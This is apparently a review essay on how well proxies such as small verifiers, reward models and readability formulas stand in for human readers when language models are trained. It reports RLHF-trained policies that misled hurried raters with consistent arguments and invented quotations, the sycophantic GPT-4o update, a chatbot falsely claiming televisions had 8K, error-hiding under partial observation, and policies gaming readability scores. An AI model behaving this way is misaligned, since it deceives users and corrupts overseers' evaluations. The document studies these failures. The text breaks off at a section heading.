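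In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used continuation to compare existing models, without training them. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Two much smaller models, with 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters, tried to finish the problems from progressively longer portions of this reasoning. Their average success rate over all the cut-off points measures how much the reasoning helps a weaker model.

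GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helping weaker ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, although its reasoning was among the longest and most repetitive. Longer reasoning generally helped more, with a correlation of 0.68. The rankings changed little when the researchers removed every portion in which the correct answer had already appeared, so revealing the answer early doesn't explain them. Scores from existing reward models were almost unrelated to how much a model's reasoning helped weaker ones.

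Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether reasoning was correct, not just to finish it. On maths, the models whose reasoning was easier to continue also produced reasoning that was easier to check. On the logic puzzles, small models raised fewer false alarms about such reasoning but were no better at finding the errors. On the science questions, the benefit disappeared after the researchers accounted for length.

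*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also cautions that a successful handover doesn't prove the weaker model understood anything. The weaker model may have solved part of the problem independently, or the stronger model may have corrected its mistakes after taking over again.

### Automatic ratings of legibility

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to ask a language model how legible some reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for rating reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. On the legibility scale, 0 means gibberish or the wrong language, 2 means some parts make sense, and 4 means a person could follow all of it. The coverage scale measures whether the reasoning includes every step needed to reach the answer. If the question asks for the long side of a right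 triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, the reasoning "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage.

The researchers did little human checking of these ratings. They took one answer to a chemistry problem that a person had judged perfect, then spoiled it by hand, replacing explanations with flowery nonsense or deleting steps. They revised the rating prompt until the ratings matched their expectations. In a larger test, they damaged reasoning automatically, for example by encoding it or switching languages every few words, and the ratings fell as expected. These tests show that the rater detects obvious damage, but not that it can identify which of two ordinary solutions people would find easier to follow.

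Such distinctions are also hard to see in the ratings because five reasoning models scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum for legibility. Switching to another rater model lowered the score of one of them, Qwen3 235B, from 97.3% to 93.6%.

Sivakumaran and colleagues used this scale, with another rater, to conclude that REMUL makes reasoning more legible. The average score rose from 93.2% to 94.1%, though it fell slightly on one of the four problem sets. Training on correctness alone lowered the average to 91.1%, which is at least consistent with the 2024 results from human raters. But nobody has calibrated the scale against readers, so a gain of 0.9 points is very weak evidence that people would notice a difference. Sivakumaran and colleagues used the scale only for measurement, and Emmons and colleagues advise against training on it because of the risk of over-optimisation.

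### From a small model to a person

The 2024 test with 75 raters is the best evidence that people can also check text that a small model can check. But the test covered a favorable case, because grade-school maths needs almost no specialist knowledge, the solutions were fairly short, and a careful reader could verify every step from the page. The newer methods would need their own human tests on harder material.

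Memory is one likely difference, although none of these studies measured it. A language model has access to every earlier line as it reads, while a person has to remember earlier lines or look back. One solution in the human test added six weights and rewrote the whole remaining sum after each addition. Each line is easy to check, but following all of them in 45 seconds without paper is tedious.

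People also seem to have less patience with length. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small models on different kinds of reasoning about the same questions. Three of the four did best with raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which is often very wordy. The researchers then showed the reasoning to 100 people, 25 for each kind, who rated on a five-point scale whether they could follow each step without confusion. The raw reasoning scored 3.46, compared with 4.54 for summaries of it and 4.84 for short explanations generated by a program. People also found the raw reasoning by far the most mentally demanding.

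These ratings measure how clear the text felt to people, not how well they understood it, and learning from a text is different from reading it. Still, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third of 12 when Roytburg and colleagues measured how well small models could continue a model's reasoning, and it scored 99.2% on the automatic legibility scale, which does not penalise length. Both proxies gave high scores to a style of reasoning that people found hard to follow, although the people and the proxies were assessing reasoning on different questions.

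A proxy that knows more or less than the human reader can misjudge whether that reader could follow a solution. A rater that knows more can overlook missing steps, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's own abilities determine which steps a solution can skip. A small verifier may lack facts that a human specialist knows. Roytburg and colleagues explain their result on graduate-level science this way, arguing that a reader who doesn't know the relevant facts can't recover them from the reasoning, however clear the steps are. A developer who wants text for chemists would therefore need a verifier that knows roughly what chemists know, not just a smaller model.

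## Reward models that predict hurried human judges

A developer can build a small verifier without people's judgments, but a reward model is trained on them. The people judging are usually short of time, and a model that predicts their verdicts accurately will also predict their mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training a policy against such a model made the policy more convincing but barely more correct. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. At the same conference in 2026, three researchers argued that much of the result came from faults in the training code.

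### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues separate three rewards. The oracle reward measures whether an output is correct, and the human reward measures whether a person with limited time approves it. The training reward is a proxy that estimates the human reward automatically. The researchers expected it to reproduce people's weaknesses, such as a preference for assertive or long answers, so a policy that learned to exploit it might fool people too. That would be worse than the nonsense that speakers sent to overconfident listeners in reference games, because a person can reject nonsense.

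They chose two tasks where they could check whether the policy's output was correct. In QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had determined the right answers. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

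For the questions, the researchers fitted a task-specific reward model to people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. No large set of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers watched how their raters checked code. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 for a program that passed the two easiest of the problem's tests and 0 for any other. This crude score was an excellent proxy by the usual standard of agreement with people. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that of actual correctness (0.49).

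The policies had 7 billion parameters. Raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from before or after training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was right. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

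| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The rate at which raters accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points for the programs. The researchers computed these rates only on items that both versions of the policy got wrong, so a change in which items it got right can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

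The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds compared with 540). Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors on the trained model's work.

Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its invented quotations supported them better. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test that a rater wrote. On one problem, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests and the untrained model's did not, although the trained model's passed 27% of the full set of tests and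 the untrained model's passed 58%. A detector that reads a model's internal activations also did little better than chance at spotting the trained model's flawed programs, though it had been nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

In an appendix, the researchers trained on the oracle reward, which gave the policy points only for right answers or fully working programs. On the 160 items tested, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs grew far less than under the original training rewards. The arguments about the passages became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and raters often chose "unsure". Raters of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. So the original training rewards caused most of the harm, not reinforcement learning itself. The experiment can't show whether those rewards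 were faulty because they copied hurried people or because they had faults of their own.

### What the reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the experiment's code, intending to build on it. With the general reward model on QuALITY, they got the same pattern, with the proxy score rising and accuracy slipping. But their trained policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

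The code turned out to cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the cut ones lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, with none of the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Because the policy usually lacked the information it needed and the reward models couldn't check its answer, it could gain little reward except by sounding right.

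Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy score, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Some of the gain may have been easy to get, because a starting accuracy of 49% is no better than guessing. The researchers attribute that low start mainly to limited fine-tuning before the RL began.

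They also ran a version that kept the new model and instructions but brought back the cut stories and the reward model without a story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected. But the reward hacking, which they define as a rising proxy score with falling accuracy, was already gone. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and they lacked the computing budget to find out which. The original pattern is therefore fragile even under the conditions that should have encouraged it most.

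But that definition is narrower than what Wen and colleagues measured with people. If the proxy score rises while accuracy stays flat, the run doesn't count as reward hacking, even though the arguments for wrong answers may have become more persuasive. Only human raters could tell whether they had, and none saw the new outputs.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They argued that people with little time can't check every claim against a long text, so a reward model that isn't given the text imitates realistic human evaluation. They also said that RL software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had neither prompted the policy to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that the earlier studies it drew on gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying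 quotations.

The reply is only partly convincing. Nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but the raters in the experiment had the passage and could search it for a quotation, while the reward model could not. The reward model was a model of a judge who knew less than the raters, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a reward model predicts hurried judges well.

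Chandna and colleagues reran only the question task with the general reward model. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, whose training reward did check something real.

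The measurements showing that people accepted more wrong outputs from these trained models still hold. A proxy that can't check whether an output is correct can teach a model to persuade. The claim that this happens under a standard training pipeline does not hold for the question task and is unresolved for the programs.

The effect of greater persuasiveness also depends on how much accuracy rises. Suppose that, in the corrected run, the share of wrong answers that raters accept had still climbed from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51 answers in 100 would have been wrong, and raters would have accepted about 24 of them. Afterwards, 28 would have been wrong, and raters would have accepted about 20. Raters would have accepted fewer wrong answers, but a reader who encountered one would have been less likely to notice the error.

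### Rewarding the appearance of success

Neither side disputes the underlying incentive. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work it out for a judge who sees only part of what happened. The judge sees an observation o, such as a log file, and not the full course of events s. From o, the judge forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which events s′ took place. If G(s) is the true value of the events, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns a different quantity:

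G_obs(s) = average of G(s′), weighted by B(s′ | o), where o is what the judge sees when s happens.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an assistant installs software, and the result is worth 1 if the software works and 0 if it doesn't. The judge sees only the log. With ordinary settings, the software works 60% of the time, and the log shows any errors but stays blank after a success. The assistant could instead suppress the error messages. Every log is then blank, and the software works only 50% of the time, because the assistant can't see what went wrong either. Or it could write a long log that proves each success. The software then works 60% of the time, but having to read the log is as bad for the judge as losing 0.1.

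A blank log is ambiguous. Suppose a trusting judge who sees one puts the chance of success at 90%, and a suspicious judge puts it at 40%.

| What the assistant does | True value | Trusting judge's score | Suspicious judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Errors suppressed | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Long log | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ordinary settings, 60% of the logs are blank and the trusting judge gives each of those 0.9, so the average score is 0.54. Suppressing errors makes every log blank, which raises the average to 0.9. Training on the trusting judge's scores therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, while training on the suspicious judge's teaches it to write long logs. Either way, the true value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. No level of trust makes the ordinary log score best, because suppressing errors makes every failure look the same as a success.

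Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation, in which the judge overestimates the policy more and the score rises. They call the long log overjustification, in which the policy gives up true value so that the judge underestimates it less. They prove that if the policy that scores best with the judge is not the best by true value, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that events fully determine what the judge sees, but not that the system intends to deceive anyone.

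When outputs are either right or wrong and the judge says yes or no, overestimation is the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted, which is close to what Wen and colleagues measured. The proof covers judges who lack information and doesn't address haste, but a rater who has time to read only a fifth of a passage is in much the same position as one who is shown only a fifth.

If the training algorithm knew exactly what the judge would believe after each log, it could partly correct for this. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF chose a poor policy. The correction found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. But nobody knows a real person's beliefs that completely, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough to determine the true values. In the installation example, letting the judge run the software would be simpler.

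### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users who rate a chatbot's replies are in a similar position, because they see the reply before they see the results of following it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

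The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

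Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The developer did test with people in this case and still missed the problem. The trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Much of this was the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. A test of whether users made better decisions or held more accurate beliefs afterwards would have had a better chance of catching the problem.

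The episode is limited evidence about causes because OpenAI's account gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. It also concerns users, not paid raters, a difference that Chandna and colleagues consider important. They accept that optimizing for users' feedback has misled users of deployed systems, but they doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the same for raters' feedback. In related experiments, assistants trained for the approval of simulated users learned to manipulate them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behavior.

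In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is difficult during training because long-term satisfaction is slow to measure.

### Judging after the consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead of waiting for them. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a model generates a likely outcome, and then a judge rates the assistant. Exaggeration can raise the judge's expectations, but it can't improve the simulated outcome, because the model that generates the outcome doesn't have access to the conversation. The researchers argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. However, a policy could still learn to steer users towards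 choices whose outcomes the simulation overrates, so systematic errors would still matter.

Their main test was an online shop. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of the three televisions on offer, but the customer can't. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without 8K scores −1. Buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable one was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

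A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated the customer, the judge and the outcomes. When the judge rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K, but none did. When the judge learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before rating the chatbot, training raised both satisfaction and true value.

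Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
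| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same immediately after the conversation, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. These ratings correlated with the value of people's decisions for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would therefore not have known that customers were worse off.

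Both chatbots had trained only on a simulated judge, so in this case gains against a proxy did carry over to people. The conditions were favorable because the purchases were imaginary, the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, and whether a purchase was suitable depended on a single fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulation.

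Training explanations on readers' preferences has failed to improve readers' decisions, which is a reason to want hindsight there too. But hindsight is harder to simulate for explanations. A product table is enough to establish whether a television has 8K, while the consequence of an explanation is what a reader can do afterwards, and simulating that takes an accurate model of the reader.

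## Automatic readability scores and what readers understand

Simulating a reader is difficult, so many developers count words and syllables instead. The best-known readability formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates the year of American schooling that someone needs to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

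A 30-word sentence averaging 1.6 syllables per word has a grade of 11.7 + 18.9 − 15.6, or about 15.0, which is university level. Adding full stops after the tenth and twentieth words lowers the grade to about 7.2 without changing a word. The grade falls even if the three resulting pieces aren't grammatical sentences, so a policy rewarded for a low grade can earn much of that reward through punctuation alone.

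Such formulas are still widely used. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, surveyed 18 papers on plain-language summarisation, which condenses research for people outside the field, and found that Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular readability measure. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) aims for at least 90 on the related Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. It describes this target as a practical proxy until people can test the summaries.

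### Training against a formula

In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) used the Flesch-Kincaid grade as part of a reward for simplifying news paragraphs. When they removed the reward for fluent English, the model learned to put full stops in the middle of sentences, which lowers the grade. Its version of a story about a Mars rover began "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". When they removed the reward for preserving content, it dropped facts, including the name of the planet.

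The reward was the product of several scores, so a very low score on any of them made the whole reward very low. One model checked the content by using the rewrite to fill in blanks in the original. Another learned during training to tell the policy's paragraphs from real ones, because a policy can exploit the flaws of a fixed fluency score. Two rules set the reward to zero if the length changed too much or if the rewrite introduced a new name. The target was a particular drop in grade, not the lowest possible grade. For a paragraph that started at grade 15, the target drop was 6.4 grades.

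Even with these safeguards, the policy did better on the formula it was trained on than on others. It lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of all 500 test paragraphs, while professional editors lowered it for 87%. On Lexile, a commercial readability score not used in training, the policy lowered the level of 72% of the paragraphs, and the editors lowered it for 79%.

Laban and colleagues then had crowdworkers read news passages of about 200 words and answer five questions on each, resubmitting until every answer was right. They took an average of 174 seconds with the original texts and 143 seconds with the policy's, and needed about four attempts with either. Much of the gain came because the policy's texts were 13% shorter. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated a speed-up of 6%, compared with 15% for the editors' versions, which were longer than the originals. Another simplification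 model, ACCESS, had lowered the grade of 86% of the test paragraphs, but its readers took 189 seconds and needed nearly seven attempts. That slowdown was not statistically significant, but the result provides no evidence that a lower grade alone helps readers.

Using a readability formula alone as the reward worked badly in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to rewrite research abstracts for the public. Their first reward was the Automated Readability Index, which resembles Flesch-Kincaid but counts characters per word instead of syllables. Training was unstable, and in early experiments the rewrites often shrank to very short summaries, sometimes a single sentence. In a version the researchers saved before training broke down, the index had fallen from 15.5 to 12.6 and the average sentence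 from 20.6 words to 16.4, but the words were hardly more common than before.

The researchers then replaced the index with two rewards, one for short sentences and one for words that are common in Wikipedia, so "big" scored higher than "colossal". The version with the lowest index reached 12.5, and its words were about 1.6 times as common as those of the model before RL. But the policy also learned to end some rewrites with stock phrases such as "All rights reserved", which lower the average sentence length. Adding that phrase to a 200-word abstract of eight sentences would lower its Flesch-Kincaid grade by about 1. These endings became more common as training went on, and appeared within a few hundred steps when the researchers put more weight on short sentences. An extra reward meant to discourage them had limited success, so the researchers used versions saved just before the writing deteriorated.

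Wang and colleagues did not test the rewrites on readers. Three of the researchers examined ten rewrites from each version and sometimes struggled to judge whether a rewrite was faithful. One abstract stated that zinc inhibits the outward movement of part of a protein channel. The rewrite said that zinc prevents the channel's parts from moving, and without specialist knowledge the researchers couldn't tell whether dropping "outward" made this false.

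Training can also remove information that readers need. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, rewarded three models for answering health questions at close to grade 6 with few medical terms. The more effective of two training methods cut the grade by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%. *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023) and *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (2024) also propose aiming for a set level. This removes the incentive to keep lowering the grade, but it doesn't control how the model reaches that level.

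To check the content, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer multiple-choice questions using each response as its source. Accuracy often fell. With responses from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), it dropped from 72% to 65% on questions that asked for advice. One response about cholesterol drugs still named statins but covered the other classes in one vague sentence. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy doesn't measure human comprehension, but people can't learn facts from a response that no longer includes them.

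*Right at My Level* (2026) uses a reward that combines the share of content words at or below a learner's level with checks on meaning and coherence. The reward doesn't include sentence length, so splitting sentences doesn't directly raise it. However, the vocabulary score still can't measure whether a text explains a difficult idea.

### How well scores match readers' ratings

Cachola and colleagues compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. The raters had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for ease of reading. The researchers also asked five language models for the same kind of rating and told them to use their own judgment, not a formula.

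| Source of the score | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 7B | 0.54 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |

Squaring these correlations shows that Flesch-Kincaid accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's ratings and the best language model for about 31%. But the sample is small. With 60 summaries, the true correlation for Dale-Chall could plausibly be from about 0.13 to 0.57, so the language models' lead over the best formulas is uncertain. The researchers also reported results for the best of three prompts, which probably slightly overstates the language models' performance.

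Long technical terms raise the grade the formulas give a text, whether or not the text explains them. One of the summaries describes a breath test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explains that this is a very serious lung disease. People gave it 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or higher.

A proxy that matched these ratings perfectly would still measure only how easy people found the reading, not what they understood. The ratings come from *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which reports three experiments with about 200 people each, using summaries at three levels of difficulty. How easy a text is also depends on who reads it, which a proxy that gives each text a single score can't reflect. The simplest versions generally suited people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more found the three levels about equally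 good to read, but they were more likely to skip parts of the simplest version, most often the part about the study's limitations.

### Easier by formula, harder to understand

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, measured comprehension as well as ratings. They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people. For each abstract, GPT-4 wrote six more summaries under different instructions, such as to prioritise simplicity or coherence. The participants were 150 crowdworkers with no medical training. For each summary they read, they answered three multiple-choice questions about the summarised study's motivation, methods and results.

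On three formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, all six kinds of GPT-4 summary scored as significantly easier to read than the human-written ones. Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries similarly, and gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the version GPT-4 wrote when told to prioritise simplicity. But they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. When they wrote down what they remembered, the amount didn't differ significantly. A developer who relied on the formulas would have chosen the summaries that led to fewer correct answers, and the ratings would have given little reason to choose either kind.

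Text written by models doesn't always score as easier to read. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five models condense about 35,600 biomedical abstracts, using researchers' summaries of about one sentence as a guide. On all seven formulas they tried, every model's summaries scored as harder than the researchers'. Much of the difference came from longer sentences. Gemma 3 averaged 28 words a sentence and the researchers 22, which accounts for about 2.4 of the 4 grade levels between them on Flesch-Kincaid. Lyu and Ke did not test readers, so the scores are no evidence that people would have understood the researchers' summaries better.

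Guo and colleagues also checked whether ten automatic metrics, none of them a readability formula, predicted comprehension. Some counted the words that a summary shared with a reference text, and others estimated its fluency, coherence or similarity in meaning. Only QAEval, the one metric that resembled a comprehension test, had a statistically significant relationship with the number of correct answers, though two measures of coherence came close. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a model can answer them from the summary.

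QAEval was still a weak predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in its score was associated with an increase of 0.039 in the comprehension score. Readers' ratings predicted comprehension about as well, at 0.037 for simplicity, 0.045 for including necessary background and 0.048 for faithfulness to the abstract. The result for background suggests that lay readers benefit from definitions and context, which the formulas ignore.

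Only 459 of the 1,346 crowdworker responses used in the main comparison passed stricter checks on attention and completion time. The researchers report that the overall patterns were similar in that smaller group.

### A learned score tested on 4,563 readers

In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Google's researchers replaced the formulas with a language model. They asked Gemini Ultra to rate a text's readability from 1 to 10, and revised its instructions using people's ratings of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts.

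A second evaluator checked fidelity. It broke the original into claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and added up penalties for errors: 4 points for a false addition, 2 for a missing claim and 1 for missing detail. The overall score was the average readability rating minus a tenth of the average penalty. Another Gemini model then repeatedly revised the simplifier's prompt to raise this score, and the researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when improvement had levelled off. The simplifier's parameters never changed, so this was gentler optimisation than RL.

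In the randomised trial, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, and the gain was about the same when readers couldn't look back at the text. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, but that figure is based on only ten questions, and three of them, with gains of 38, 28 and 28 points, account for about two-thirds of it. The average gain across the other subjects was only about two points.

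Comprehension scores rose by between 3.5 and 5.5 points each in finance, law, and aerospace and computing. The overall average gain was 3.9, so readers of simplified texts in the remaining two subjects, biology and literature, must have done slightly worse as a group, though a difference that small could be chance. Yet readers' confidence in their answers rose significantly in both, and by 0.24 on a five-point scale across all subjects. The researchers conclude that a gain in confidence is a poor proxy for a gain in comprehension. A developer who had measured only confidence would have thought the simplifier helped in biology and literature too.

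The trial had no group that read texts simplified with the first prompt. Those texts might have worked nearly as well, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the 824 rounds from the benefit of simplification in general. It is still good evidence that a developer can optimise for a readability score and a fidelity score together and produce text that people understand better than the original.

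### Why the two results differ

The most important difference between the studies is what they compared the model's text with. Google's researchers compared simplified texts with the originals, while Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4's summaries with summaries people had written for lay readers. Both results can be true, because a model's text may be easier to understand than a journal article but harder than a good human explanation of it.

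The models also had different tasks. Google's simplifier had to keep all the content, and the fidelity score penalised it for losing any. The simplifier often added definitions, even when these made the text longer. In the passage with the largest gain, it explained emphysema as "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs". GPT-4 had to summarise each abstract, which meant leaving things out. It was prompted for qualities such as accuracy, but no fidelity score guided the writing.

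The questions in Guo and colleagues' study may have favored the human-written summaries. The researchers had Llama 3 write the questions and then reviewed them by hand, but they don't make clear which text Llama 3 worked from. If it used the human-written summaries, those would certainly contain the answers, while GPT-4's summaries might not. Google's researchers, by contrast, wrote their questions without seeing the simplified texts.

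Subject matter can't explain why one study favored the model and the other didn't, because Guo and colleagues used only biomedical texts, the field in which Google's simplifier helped most. Subject matter probably does affect the size of the gain, since simplification tended to help more on questions that readers of the original text found hard, and many of those were biomedical.

### Summaries written for one reader

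*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by a newer model, GPT-5.2, with summaries by expert writers. Fifty people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 then used the conversation to write a summary for them. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

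The experts' summaries were a harder comparison than the original texts in Google's trial, but the experiment can't show that personalisation caused the gain. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the personalised ones. The conversation also gave people another chance to learn about the topic, and the two kinds of summary differed in length and style.

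People rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, including simplicity and faithfulness. But people who gave higher ratings did not understand more, and the correlations between ratings and comprehension were no larger than 0.08. Guo and colleagues had found a weak relationship between the two.

Chan and colleagues also had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader, and used GPT-5.2 to judge the results. When GPT-5.2 was the writer, its summaries addressed 56% of readers' questions with a structured profile of the reader, up from 43% without one. But the share of claims that the source supported fell from 98% to 95%, and the share of explanations going beyond the source that the judge could verify fell from 64% to 51%.

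The form of the profile mattered too. When the prompt presented the reader's details as a first-person life story, 6.5% of the summaries by the small model Qwen3-4B reinforced biases about protected groups. Two other models did this occasionally, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 never did.

The judge checked the added explanations against only five excerpts from medical literature, so some of the claims it couldn't verify may have been true. The problem remains for anyone building a training reward, because lay readers often need definitions and background that the original lacks, and comparing the text with the original can't show whether those additions are correct.

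## Language models that stand in for readers of AI explanations

Sometimes an AI model has to explain its own decision, as when it predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. Researchers can't easily write a comprehension test for such an explanation because usually nobody knows the model's real reasons. Instead, they check whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in other cases. The more it helps, the higher the explanation's simulatability.

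### The test, step by step

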